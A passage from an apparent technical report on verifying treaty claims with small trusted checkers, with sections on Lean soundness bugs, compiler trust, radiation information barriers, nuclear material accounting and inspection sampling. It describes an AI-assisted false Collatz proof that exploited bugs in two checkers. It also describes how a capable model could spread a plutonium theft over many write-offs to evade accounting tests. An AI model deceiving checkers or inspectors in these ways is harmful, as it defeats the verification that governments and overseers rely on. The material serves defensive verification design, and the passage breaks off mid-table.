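The checker's running time needs a fixed limit, because even a short certificate can take an enormous amount of work to check. The limit should be set in steps rather than seconds. Otherwise, a fast machine might accept a certificate that a slow one can't finish checking in time. Lean's kernel used to stop when it ran out of a type of working memory that varied between machines, and the August release notes describe replacing this limit with a fixed count.

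The input format has to be strict, with one way to write each certificate and a maximum size. *who watches the watchers* (2026) describes a failure that occurred when the verified compression program written in Lean read a 156-byte file that listed the size of its contents as about 18 billion gigabytes. The number overflowed the computer's arithmetic, so Lean's supporting software reserved 23 bytes of memory and then read data into them with no effective limit. A plutonium checker could require exactly five whole numbers of at most 20 digits each and reject anything else before doing any arithmetic.

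### Checkers with proofs of their own

Short code can still be wrong, as LEDA's matching checker was, so researchers have proved some checkers correct. Rizkallah used the proof assistant Isabelle to do this for a checker of shortest routes in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*. A checker like this could confirm the minimum journey times in the warhead passport's rules.

Suppose the road from site A to site B takes 5 hours, the road from B to C takes 4, and the direct road from A to C takes 10. The generator outputs 0, 5 and 9 hours as the quickest times from A to A, B and C. The checker tests every road for a shortcut: 0 + 5 is not less than 5, 5 + 4 is not less than 9, and 0 + 10 is not less than 9. It also tests that the last road on each reported route brings the total to exactly the reported time. If every test passes, no route from A to C takes less than 9 hours.

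Rizkallah proved that times passing these tests are the shortest, and that the program accepts exactly when they pass. The program and its proof come to about 450 lines. However, the proof covers a pseudo-code version of the checker, and somebody would still have to turn that into a working program. The underlying theory also gives no guarantees for inputs that break its assumptions, and even allows a checker to run forever on them. A treaty checker needs guarantees for those inputs too, because a rival supplies the input.

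Questions with yes-or-no choices need a different certificate. A *SAT solver* is a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. If there is none, it can output a proof, usually in a format called DRAT. For example, take four records about a truck:

1. It stopped at a depot or its seal broke.
2. If it stopped, the seal broke.
3. If the seal broke, it stopped.
4. It did not both stop and break its seal.

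The proof's first line is "the seal broke". The checker tests this by assuming that the seal did not break. Record 1 then implies that the truck stopped, and from that record 2 implies that the seal broke, which contradicts the assumption. The second line is a contradiction. Given that the seal broke, record 3 implies that the truck stopped and record 4 implies that it did not, so no history fits all four records.

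A DRAT checker has to find the relevant records, which takes complicated code when there are millions to search. The newer LRAT format lists those records at each line. In *Certifying SAT Proofs*, Heule, Hunt and Kaufmann (2017) used an unverified program to add these lists and remove redundant steps, sometimes 99% of them. Mistakes by that program can't make the final checker accept a false result, because Heule and colleagues proved that the checker accepts a proof only if the formula has no solution. Finding a proof took about 35% of the total time, adding the lists 55%, and the verified check 10%.

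Their checker also prints the formula it has just checked, so that the user can compare it with the original and catch any errors the checker made in reading the input. Two governments could do the same with a treaty claim.

Checkers for general mathematics are larger. The kernel of Milawa, a theorem prover, is about 2,000 lines of code in the programming language Lisp. *Verification of Milawa down to Machine Code* (Myreen, 2019) describes a soundness proof that covers both the kernel and the roughly 7,000 machine instructions of the Lisp system running it. This is more than 200 times the length of the plutonium checker, but a small team could still read it.

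### The bugs that AI helped find in Lean

Between 22 July and 14 September 2026, Lean's developers fixed at least eight bugs that could let a false proof pass. AI helped find at least five. Lean's release notes credit the first to Patrick Hulin, working with the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

Three days after that fix, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains that the proof passed both the official kernel and nanoda, a separately written checker. The official kernel failed to check one part of an expression, while nanoda checked that part but had an unrelated bug. The proof exploited both bugs. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug because its developers had copied the design of that part. The developers of nanoda had fixed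 their bug a week before the official one came to light, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

In May 2025, Rute (2025) asked on a Lean forum for a checker that people could reasonably trust with AI-written proofs. Lean's developers now recommend a tool called comparator for proofs that may be deceptive, but according to Lean's notes, the bug behind the Collatz proof could get past comparator too. The September fixes closed three more ways to prove "False". OpenAI's internal models found all three, and one of the false proofs also passed nanoda.

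A false proof can look valid even when the kernel has no fault. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how a flaw in a function that cuts up text made Lean display check marks beside a nonsensical proof. *Prover Agent* (2025) mentions earlier bugs in a search command and in a program that passes proofs to Lean.

In a 2012 reply to Schmalz (2012), Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote that he had never seen a soundness bug in a theorem prover spoil a piece of work, but that unrealistic models and incorrect axioms had spoilt many. His experience is still reassuring for honest users, who are unlikely to trigger a soundness bug by accident. The September bugs, for example, needed deliberately constructed input. But a treaty checker has to expect that kind of input from a rival with a strong AI.

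Several of Lean's bugs were in its support for elaborate data types or in code that makes it faster. The plutonium checker has neither, so a designer should use the simplest certificate format that can express the claim. Some claims do need Lean, and even with a flawless kernel, their proofs would still rest on the assumption that Lean's logic doesn't contradict itself, as *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out.

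### Inspecting the checker together

If a certificate contains no secrets, each government can run the checker on its own computer. The two sides still need to agree on what the program does, and could proceed as follows:

1. They agree on a written description of the format and tests, and on one reference program, and record the hash of each.
2. Each side writes its own checker from the description, without copying the reference code.
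3. Each side builds the reference program on its own equipment, and they compare the results byte by byte.
4. Each side tests all the checkers on certificates with planted errors.
5. If they have to share a machine, the inspectors choose it at random from a batch, dismantle some of the others and seal the chosen one.

Both sides should accept a certificate only if every checker accepts it. A false claim would then pass only if every checker had a bug that let it through, but a single faulty checker could reject an honest certificate. When checkers disagree, both sides should investigate together, because the disagreement can expose bugs that neither checker would catch alone, as Lean's developers say of their independent kernels. Makarius, an Isabelle developer, has asked for an independent Isabelle checker and a second implementation of the programming language that Isabelle runs on.

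Each planted certificate should contain only one error, because a checker that misses one error might still reject the certificate for another. The testers can also delete one test at a time from the checker and see whether a bad certificate passes. Without the sign test, for example, the checker should accept the weights 0, −1 and 1 as proof of the false 3 kg limit. If deleting a test lets no bad certificate through, the set of planted certificates is incomplete.

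The treaty also needs a procedure for repairing the checker. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the July bug report, but two governments would have to approve any change. In the meantime they could stop accepting new certificates, and after the repair they should recheck every stored one.

In step 5, dismantling one machine may reveal the tampering if the host has doctored all ten in the batch. If the host has doctored only one, the inspectors have a 10% chance of choosing it for use.

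### Can the compiler be trusted?

People inspect source code, but computers run the machine code that a compiler makes from it. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described how a compiler could hide an attack. An attacker alters the compiler so that it inserts a back door whenever it compiles a particular program, such as a treaty checker. The altered compiler also recognises its own source code, and when somebody uses it to build a new compiler, it inserts both alterations into the new one. The attacker can then remove every trace of the attack from the source code. Inspectors who read all of the source will find nothing, and if they build a new compiler with the altered one, it will still contain the attack.

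A *reproducible build* turns the same source into exactly the same bytes every time, so comparing builds exposes a copy altered on only one side. The comparison does not help if both sides used the same corrupt compiler. With separate compilers, an attacker would have to corrupt both, but even uncorrupted compilers produce different bytes from the same source.

A method called diverse double-compiling gets around this. Suppose Russian inspectors want to test an American compiler. They build its source with a Russian compiler, then use the result to build the same source again. If neither compiler contains a hidden attack, the second build should match, byte for byte, what the American compiler produces from its own source. If the two match, the American compiler can contain an attack only if the Russian one contains the same attack. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as a date or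 folder name in the output. Lean's developers removed some variation of this kind in August by making its build tool pack identical files into identical archives on any machine.

Milawa's proof avoids much of the problem by covering the machine code itself. For very small checkers, programmers can write the machine code by hand.

### A radiation detector with a 1970s chip

The two sides have to share a machine when it handles data that only one of them may see. Radiation from a warhead can confirm that it is genuine, but detailed measurements would reveal its design. An *information barrier* takes the measurements and shows only pass or fail. The host has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to be sure that it has no hidden switch. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), the physicist Alexander Glaser explains that a host who owns the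 weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make it show a green light at will. In a story of Glaser's, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, a Russian inspector said an American test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery.

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer with a 6502 processor. Earlier prototypes had used chips with millions of transistors, and one ran Windows XP. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have reconstructed its whole circuit from photographs. It was designed in the 1970s, before anyone had imagined using it to inspect warheads, so its designers are very unlikely to have planned a back door for that purpose. The chip is also so slow that hiding extra functions in it would be hard.

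The device compares an item with a *template*, a measurement of an item both sides accept as genuine. It records 262,144 gamma rays in two to three minutes and sorts them by energy into 12 groups. For each group it calculates (M − T)²/T, where M is the measured count and T is the template's count, then adds up the results. If T is 10,000 and M is 10,300, that group adds 9. Chance alone adds about 1 per group, so a matching item should score around 12. Kütt and Glaser set the pass limit at 100, but say negotiators would have to choose the limit for real inspections.

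The experiment used radioactive cobalt as the genuine item and the same cobalt with a weak caesium source as the fake. In 150 measurements of each, the scores fell into clearly separate groups. This is a good result for about 4,000 bytes of code, but 150 trials without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 2%. The experiment also involved no warhead or plutonium.

The inspectors would still have to trust some other parts. The cards that power the detector and digitise its signals contain newer components, and a host could put a modern chip in an old casing. Kütt and Glaser suggest examining chips with X-ray microscopes or confirming their age. The template is secret and needs safe storage, possibly on punched cards.

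A 6502 processor could check the plutonium weights almost instantly. A modern server can check one of the warhead passport's zero-knowledge proofs in milliseconds, but by a rough estimate the 6502 could take hours or days. States may therefore have to choose between a chip they can inspect fully and a more powerful type of certificate.

### What one bit can reveal

If the detector displayed its score, inspectors could compare scores for different items and gradually work out the template. They could learn even more from a message such as "rejected, too many counts in group 7". A single accept-or-reject bit reveals much less, and leaves less room for hidden messages than a long signed data file does.

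But twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so the treaty has to limit how many times inspectors can run the device and restrict who chooses the items. Inspectors could also time the device's answer to estimate how strongly an item radiates. Kütt and Glaser's prototype stops after a fixed number of gamma rays, which takes about 131 seconds at 2,000 a second but only 87 seconds at 3,000. The device should instead always take the same amount of time to show its answer.

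An inspected state that needs to know why a certificate failed can run its own copy of the checker in private.

### How an outsider could judge a checker

A third state or an independent expert could use these criteria:

- One specialist can read the whole program, including the part that reads the input, in a few days.
- A machine-checked proof shows that the checker accepts only true claims, given the agreed data, or only with a stated chance of error. The proof covers the code that runs.
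- At least two teams have written checkers without sharing code, and have explained every disagreement between them.
- Separate toolchains have passed a double-compiling test, and anyone can reproduce the final program byte for byte.
- The planted errors expose the removal of any single test from the code.
- The limits on input size and number of steps are public, and the checker rejects anything that exceeds them.
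- On shared machines, the answer appears at a fixed time and reveals one bit, and the number of runs has a limit.
- Independent teams have recently attacked the checker with the strongest AI available and published what they found. A clean record means little if nobody has tried.

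## Accounting for nuclear material with uncertain measurements

Even a perfect checker relies on the numbers it is given. The plutonium example assumed that no more than 3 kg could be missing from the first plant. At a real plant, a limit like that comes from the accounts. The operator calculates how much plutonium should be in the building, measures how much is there, and compares the difference with its instruments' usual measurement error.

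### The material balance

An operator draws a boundary around part of a plant and measures whatever crosses it. At intervals, often once a year, it also measures everything inside. The *material balance* for the period between two of these stocktakings is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg, receives 700 kg and ships 690 kg. According to its records, 130 kg should be left. If the stocktaking shows 127 kg, the *material unaccounted for* is 3 kg.

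The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary says the result should be zero where a plant handles only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, and that any other result is a problem to investigate. A plant that handles plutonium as liquid or powder will almost never get zero. The 3 kg could have been stolen or be stuck to the inside of a pipe, or it may never have existed. The result can also be negative, which means the plant seems to have gained plutonium.

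### Errors that average out and errors that add up

A *random error* differs from one measurement to the next. When errors are independent, the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of their total is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. Suppose a plant measures 8,000 kg of plutonium as 100 batches of 80 kg, each with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 1%, or 0.8 kg. The total then has a standard deviation of √100 × 0.8 = 8 kg, or only 0.1%, because readings that are too high largely offset readings that are too low.

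A *systematic error* stays the same over a series of measurements, for example because a technician has set a scale slightly wrong. If every batch reads 0.8 kg too high, the errors add up to 80 kg, and repeating the measurements on the same scale won't reduce them. With both kinds of error at 1%, the standard deviation of the total is √(8² + 80²), or about 80.4 kg. Eliminating the random error would reduce this by less than half a kilogram.

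Operators reduce systematic errors by measuring reference samples of known content and correcting their instruments, but some unknown bias always remains. Part of this bias can cancel out. If the same scale weighs plutonium entering and leaving a plant, and reads 1% high both times, the balance hardly changes. Reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel, benefit less because the operator has to use different methods to measure the plutonium when it arrives, dissolved in a tank of acid, and when it leaves, typically as powder in cans.

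### How much, and how soon

The standard safeguards agreement provides for the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" without giving a figure for either. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the American policy institute NPEC, describes how an advisory group later set figures for both phrases and for the acceptable risks of missed diversions and false alarms. The table combines the significant quantities and conversion times in the IAEA's 2022 glossary with the detection goals in the 2001 edition. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb.

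| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide or nitrate | One month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

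The goals are fairly loose for the most dangerous materials. A state that stole plutonium metal could have finished weapon parts weeks before the month ended, although the conversion times assume that it has already built and tested everything else it needs. The 2001 glossary also allowed longer detection times in states where the agency had concluded there was no secret nuclear activity.

The IAEA also has standard figures for the uncertainty of a whole material balance, as a share of the material: 0.2% for enrichment plants, 0.5% for plutonium fuel factories, 1% for plutonium reprocessing plants and 25% for waste stores. According to its *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022), these figures date from the 1970s and nobody has revised them. A good modern reprocessing plant may therefore do better than 1%.

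### A plant that handles eight tonnes a year

Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to produce roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. With a measurement uncertainty of 1% of that output, the annual material balance would have a standard deviation of about 80 kg.

Inspectors have to choose how much material must be unaccounted for before they raise an alarm. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. A loss of exactly 132 kg would raise the alarm only half the time, since measurement errors are as likely to make the measured loss too small as too large. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger. The smallest loss the inspectors would reliably detect is therefore about 3.29 × 80 = 263 kg, or some 33 significant quantities.

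If the state took 8 kg in a year, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if it took nothing, so the annual balance is practically useless for detecting a theft of that size. Lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 1%, the example value in the 2022 glossary, raises the smallest loss that can be reliably detected to about 318 kg.

Better instruments would help, but probably not enough. If the plant halved its measurement uncertainty to 0.5%, the smallest loss it could reliably detect would still be about 132 kg. To reliably detect a loss of 8 kg, it would need a standard deviation of 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of its output. Critics have long made this argument. NPEC's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* traces it to a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who concluded that the IAEA could not meet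 its own detection goals at large plutonium plants.

The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably find grows with the amount of material a plant handles. At a laboratory that handles 100 kg a year with the same 1% uncertainty, the standard deviation is 1 kg, so inspectors can reliably find a loss of about 3.3 kg. With this method, they can find the loss of a full significant quantity at plants that handle up to about 240 kg a year.

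### Closing the books more often

A monthly balance at the large plant covers about 667 kg. At 1% uncertainty, its standard deviation is 6.7 kg, and the smallest loss inspectors can reliably detect within the month is about 22 kg. A weekly balance covers 154 kg, which lowers the smallest detectable loss to about 5 kg. This lower threshold is the attraction of *near-real-time accountancy*, in which the operator continuously records every item and its measurement uncertainty and shares the record with inspectors almost immediately.

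The weekly figure is too optimistic because every balance also includes an opening and a closing stock. A working plant can't empty its tanks and pipes each week, so the operator has to estimate part of what they hold. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 4 kg, the standard deviation of the weekly balance is about 5.9 kg, and the smallest loss that can be reliably found rises back to 19 kg. Weekly testing also produces more false alarms. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, 52 tests would produce two or three a year, so inspectors would have to set a higher alarm level for each test.

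Frequent balances work best against a sudden theft. A state that took 8 kg over a year would remove about 150 grams a week, which no weekly test would detect. Inspectors would have to look at the running total. An early analysis held by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found the same difference. Its baseline safeguards could detect an abrupt diversion at plants handling up to about 1,500 kg a year, but could not detect a slow diversion at a plant of that size until the designers added special features. Plants handling 8,000 to 10,000 kg would probably need further measures, according to the analysis.

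The significance of a running total depends on whether the measurement errors are independent from month to month. Suppose twelve monthly balances each show 5 kg unaccounted for. Each is below the monthly alarm level of 11 kg, but they total 60 kg. If the monthly errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of √12 × 6.7, or about 23 kg, and 60 kg is far above the alarm level of 38 kg. If the same uncorrected bias affects every month, the standard deviation is 12 × 6.7, or about 80 kg, and 60 kg is within the normal range of error. Two governments that disagreed about the errors could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same records. Recalibrating the instruments each month against fresh standards would make the errors more nearly independent.

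### Where the missing plutonium was

The press release for a study by NPPP (2014), a non-proliferation research project at the University of Texas, lists Japan, France, Britain and Iran as countries with serious accounting failures. The best-known cases in Japan, France and Britain have fairly ordinary explanations, but some of these took years to establish.

In January 2003 Japanese officials disclosed that the accounts of the Tokai reprocessing plant were short 206 kg of plutonium after 25 years of operation, about 3% of the amount that should have come out. The expected amount was based on a calculation of how much plutonium the reactors had made. A few months later the officials attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to discarded fuel cladding, which left 59 kg unexplained.

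An outsider could check the decay part with the dates and composition of the fuel. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of 14.35 years, so 38% of it has decayed after ten years. The waste figure is much less certain, since the IAEA's 25% for waste stores would give the 106 kg a standard deviation of about 26 kg. A constant 1% bias over the roughly 6,900 kg involved would produce a difference of 69 kg, which is more than the remaining 59 kg. That shortfall is therefore statistically ordinary, even though it amounts to seven significant quantities.

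The discrepancy at a nearby fuel factory, the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility, came from *hold-up*, meaning material that collects inside equipment. By 1994 about 69 kg of plutonium had built up as dust in the factory's automated production line. Detectors outside the equipment could show that plutonium was there, but measuring the amount accurately was harder. Even a measurement accurate to 15% would have had a standard deviation of 10 kg. The operator stopped production, cleaned out the equipment, and in late 1996 reported that it had reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kg.

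People sometimes confuse two 2005 reports about plutonium at Sellafield, in north-west England. In February, the published accounts for the previous financial year showed 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. The operator said this was within the expected measurement error and there was no sign of a real loss. In April, workers at the site's THORP reprocessing plant found that a broken pipe had leaked about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel, containing about 160 kg of plutonium, into a sealed concrete cell. A discrepancy in the accounts helped prompt the camera inspection that found the leak, but by then it had gone on for at least eight months, and the detection goal for plutonium in irradiated material is three months. The liquid had escaped before it reached the tank where the plant measured its plutonium, so a balance that started at that tank would have missed the leak.

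None of these cases is known to have involved diversion. They are still a problem for verification, because a diversion of the same size might have looked much the same until someone cleaned out the equipment or sent in a camera.

According to NPPP's study, experts have discussed improvements to safeguards for decades, but industry opposition, cost and concerns about sovereignty have prevented their adoption. NPPP wants states to stop expanding plutonium recycling.

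### Seals and cameras

Accounting alone cannot establish whether material is missing from a large plant, so the IAEA supplements it with containment and surveillance. Walls, containers and seals restrict access to the material, while cameras and radiation monitors record its movements. If a seal on a measured container is intact a year later, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again.

These measures provide useful evidence because their sensitivity does not depend on the plant's output. A doorway monitor can detect a few kilograms whether the plant handles 100 kg a year or 8 tonnes. But a broken seal or a gap in a recording does not prove that anyone took material, and according to the 2022 glossary, inspectors ultimately resolve such anomalies by verifying the material itself. That works well for a sealed can, but in a large hall full of tanks and pipes, inspectors have to rely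 on the same weak measurements that made the cameras necessary. Installing two independent systems makes this situation less likely, since both would have to fail at once.

The IAEA also describes a near-real-time system that automatically compares the operator's declared events with events recorded by sensors. It can confirm that the two match before the operator takes an irreversible step, such as welding a canister of spent fuel shut. A small checker could do this comparison by testing whether every declared movement has a matching sensor event within an agreed time, and whether every sensor event has a matching declaration. Without the second test, an undeclared movement would pass. A falsified sensor would defeat both tests.

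### A certificate for a material balance

A certificate for a balance needs three things: signed entries for all the measurements, an error model that both sides agreed on beforehand, and a statistical test that the checker can recompute. The error model gives the random and systematic error for each method, and specifies which measurements share a systematic error. The checker then does the following:

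1. It confirms that the operator committed to every entry before the test, and that no batch appears twice.
2. It compares the opening stock with the closing stock in the previous certificate.
3. It matches each shipment with a signed receipt from the plant that received it, within an agreed tolerance.
4. It recomputes the material unaccounted for and its standard deviation.
5. It rejects the balance if the standard deviation is above an agreed maximum.
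6. It compares the result with the alarm level.

Step 5 is necessary because a cheating state benefits from poor measurements. In what the glossary calls *diversion into MUF*, a state removes plutonium, keeps truthful records and relies on measurement uncertainty to hide the loss. If the state could claim an error of 3% instead of 1%, the alarm level at the large plant would rise from 132 kg to 395 kg.

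The two sides could take their error model from the IAEA's target values, which give separate random and systematic errors for each measurement method. The agency derives these values from more than 30 years of paired measurements, in which an operator and an inspector measured the same material, and outside experts then review the values. They describe what a typical laboratory should achieve under normal conditions. A particular plant may do worse, so inspectors would have to keep comparing their own readings with the operator's.

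The most useful claim for such a certificate is an upper limit on the loss. If the material unaccounted for is 1.3 kg and the standard deviation is 1 kg, the limit at 95% confidence is 1.3 + 1.645, or about 2.9 kg, which could be the source of a constraint like d1 ≤ 3. In the earlier 5 kg certificate, the second plant's limit had a weight of zero, so an error there would not affect the result. The only risks would be the 5% risk from the first plant's limit and any doubt about the shared limit on truck journeys. The weaker 7 kg certificate used the measured limits of both plants, so if each has a 5% risk of error, the total risk could be as high as 10%.

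At the 8-tonne plant, even a balance of exactly zero gives an upper limit of 132 kg on the missing material, so no generator can certify from that balance alone that less than 8 kg is missing. Seals and cameras might support a tighter limit, but both governments would have to agree on how much to trust them.

### What the AI could add

Estimates of hold-up are among the least reliable figures in the accounts. In 2009 the operator of a closed French fuel factory at Cadarache said that the plant's hold-up, which it had estimated at about 8 kg, might be 39 kg. An AI could improve such estimates by combining temperatures, flow rates, radiation readings and the plant's history to work out how much plutonium is likely to be in each pipe.

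A checker can confirm that such an estimate lies between zero and the capacity of the equipment, but it cannot recompute the estimate without trusting a large neural network, which the scheme is meant to avoid. It can also test the AI's record. Suppose the AI has committed to 20 earlier estimates, each with a stated standard deviation, and cleaning later revealed the true amounts. The checker measures each error in standard deviations, squares it, and adds up the results, much as Kütt and Glaser's detector did with its gamma-ray counts. An honest and well-calibrated model should score around 20, and will score above 31 only about 5% of the time. A good score is decent evidence for the next estimate if the plant keeps running in the same way. It is much weaker evidence if the state chose which equipment to clean, or if somebody trained the model to underestimate one particular pipe.

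Searching for patterns across many balances may suit an AI even better. It might notice that losses cluster around one scale, or that small discrepancies always fall just below the alarm level. The generator would list the entries involved, and the checker would recompute the statistic. However, an AI that tries 1,000 patterns on data from an honest state will find about 50 that are significant at the 5% level by chance. The checker would need to know how many patterns the AI had tried, and the inspecting state cannot easily prove that number to its rival. A better procedure is to commit to the suspected pattern and test it on the next few months of data.

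The inspected state can also use AI to hide a theft in the same accounts. Operators legitimately write off plutonium as waste, process losses or corrections to earlier entries. The glossary warns that unverified entries of this kind can serve as "MUF tuners", which adjust the material unaccounted for (MUF) to whatever value the operator wants. A capable model could spread a 20 kg theft over hundreds of plausible write-offs and keep the MUF near zero every month, so the accounts would easily pass the statistical test. To prevent this, a treaty could limit the total a plant may write off without independent measurement, and have the checker count anything above that limit as missing.

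## Random inspections and how much assurance they give

A cap on write-offs covers only material that has supposedly gone, so inspectors also have to compare the list of remaining material with the cans on the shelves. Suppose a store's list shows 1,000 sealed cans, each with 0.8 kg of plutonium. A state would have to empty ten of them to get a significant quantity. Measuring every can might take months, so inspectors measure a random sample and accept a known risk of missing the empty ones.

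### How many cans to measure

Let N be the number of items on the list, d the number of false ones and n the number that inspectors measure. They miss the violation only if all d false items lie outside the sample. The first lies outside it with probability (N − n)/N. If it does, N − 1 items remain, of which N − n − 1 are outside the sample, so the second also escapes with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1). Multiplying d fractions of this kind gives the exact chance of a miss. When d is small compared with N − n, every fraction is close to 1 − n/N, and the product is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting that equal to β, the accepted chance of a miss, and solving for n gives:

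n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

With β = 5% and ten empty cans, 0.05^(1/10) is about 0.741, so inspectors need about 1,000 × 0.259 = 259 measurements. The exact product gives 258. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, made the same comparison for the IAEA's own approximation and found that it overestimates the number of measurements needed by at most three.

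| False items among 1,000 | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 2 | 777 |
| 10 | 259 |
| 50 | 59 |
| 100 | 30 |

Sampling, like the protocols for robust computations, therefore suits violations that matter only if they are large. If the number of false items grows in proportion to the list, a longer list barely changes the number of inspections needed. About 300 inspections will find a 1% falsification in a list of 100,000. But if just ten false items would matter in a list that long, inspectors need almost 26,000 inspections.

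If a state had ten or more false entries, a random sample of 259 had at most a 5% chance of missing them all. A clean sample therefore doesn't mean that the state is 95% likely to be honest, because that probability also depends on how likely cheating seemed beforehand. An analyst who had put the probability of such cheating at 50% should lower it to about 5%, and one who had started at 10% should lower it to about half a percent. Sampling also cannot prove that every entry is true. Guidance for plant inspectors from the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) describes the same limit, saying that sampling can show only that infestation is below some level, never that a pest is absent. Nor can a sample drawn from the list reveal a site that is missing from it.

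The value of d also depends on how much the items vary. The IAEA's plans assume that all the items in a group hold the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when the amounts differ and a thief empties as few items as possible. If the cans average 0.8 kg but eight of them hold 1 kg, the thief can take 8 kg by emptying those eight instead of ten average cans, and the sample has to grow from 259 to 313. A checker can find d by adding up the entries in the committed list, largest first, and counting how many it takes to reach 8 kg.

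### Drawing the sample together

The formula assumes that every can is equally likely to end up in the sample. Neither state will take the other's word for that, so they have to draw it jointly:

1. The inspected state commits to its list, and inspectors seal the store.
2. The inspecting state picks a long random number and sends only its hash.
3. The inspected state replies openly with a random number of its own.
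4. The inspecting state adds the two, and a published formula turns the total into a list of cans.
5. On arrival at the store, the inspectors reveal their number. The host checks it against the hash and opens the entries for the chosen cans.
6. Both sides sign the measurements and publish the record, or exchange it privately if the entries are secret.

Steps 2 to 4 adapt a method that the computer scientist Manuel Blum described in 1981 for tossing a coin by telephone. Suppose the inspecting state picks 412 and the inspected state replies with 873. The total is 1,285, and subtracting 1,000 gives can 285. The inspected state had not seen the 412, so it could not choose a number that would lead to a harmless can, and the hash prevented the inspecting state from changing the 412 afterwards. The result is random if either state chose at random. To get a whole sample, the formula hashes the total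 together with 1, 2, 3 and so on, and converts each hash into a can number, skipping repeats.

The inspecting state learns the result first, so it could refuse to reveal its number when it had hoped for a different store. If it refuses, it should forfeit that inspection. Letting the inspected state learn the result first would be worse, because a cheating state could force a redraw by claiming to have lost its number. Each draw would give it a new 5% chance of a favorable result, which adds up to about 40% over ten draws.

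The checker can replay all of this by recomputing the hash and the sample, matching each opened entry to the committed list, and confirming that every chosen can has a signed measurement within the agreed tolerance. If the host declares a chosen can temporarily inaccessible, that can has to count as a failure until someone measures it. Otherwise a state with ten empty cans could avoid detection by declaring an empty can inaccessible whenever one was chosen.

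### Predictable draws and moving cans

If the inspected state can predict which cans will be drawn, it can put its empty cans among the 741 that nobody will measure, which cuts the chance of detection from 95% to zero. Swapping cans after the draw works nearly as well. On average, only two or three of the ten empty cans will be in the sample, so a state with one night's notice and a way around the seals would only have to replace those few with full ones. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, RAND Corporation, 1962) warned that a state might tamper with the collection from which inspectors draw their sample.

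American planners worked out a way to select shelters for inspection by drawing balls for the MX, a missile they intended to move among thousands of shelters. Berinati and Henry (1980), in *A Comparison of the Characteristics of Three Sampling Schemes*, considered a force of 200 missiles in 4,000 shelters. In one scheme, a neutral party encloses a numbered ball for each shelter in a cover with a different number, and only the missiles' owner knows which cover hides which ball. The owner removes the balls for the 200 occupied shelters, declaring the other 3,800 empty. The inspectors draw from the remaining balls and open only the covers they draw, so they never learn where the 200 declared missiles are. By Berinati and Henry's formula, 100 inspections would almost certainly expose a violation involving 200 illegal missiles, but would expose one involving 20 only about 41% of the time, which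 they thought might be unacceptable.

In another scheme in their comparison, the owner declares its missiles after the random draw, which gives it a chance to tailor false reports to the result. The neutral party sorts the shelters at random into 200 sets of 20, and the owner then reports how many missiles each set contains. Suppose the owner has 120 illegal missiles and the inspectors open one set. If the owner reports the pattern that an honest force would probably show, the inspectors have a 48% chance of finding an illegal missile. The owner can cut this to about 30% by choosing its false reports more cleverly. It would have to report 52 empty sets where about 71 are normal, which would look suspicious. If the owner had to commit to a list before the draw, it could not tailor its reports this way.

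### Coarse tests for many cans, precise tests for a few

The figures so far assume that every measurement is perfect. If an instrument detects a false can only with probability p, the required sample grows from n to roughly n/p. At p = 80%, a sample of 259 cans grows to 324. If only one can is empty, no sample is large enough, because measuring all 1,000 cans once gives only an 80% chance of finding it.

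Instruments also raise false alarms, and *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) notes that it is natural for models of inspection to include both kinds of error. With a false alarm rate of 1% per can, 324 measurements in an honest store will produce about three alarms. Inspectors should measure those cans again with something more precise before anyone makes an accusation.

The thief doesn't have to empty the cans, either. Taking 8 grams from each of the 1,000 also yields 8 kg, and a quick radiation check would miss it. The IAEA combines three types of measurement, for gross, partial and bias defects, meaning items that are wholly false, partly false or slightly short. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a training presentation, covers these types and the method of combining them. With invented but plausible sensitivities, a plan for the store could look like this:

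| Test | Smallest loss it notices | Thief's best plan against it | Cans affected | Sample |
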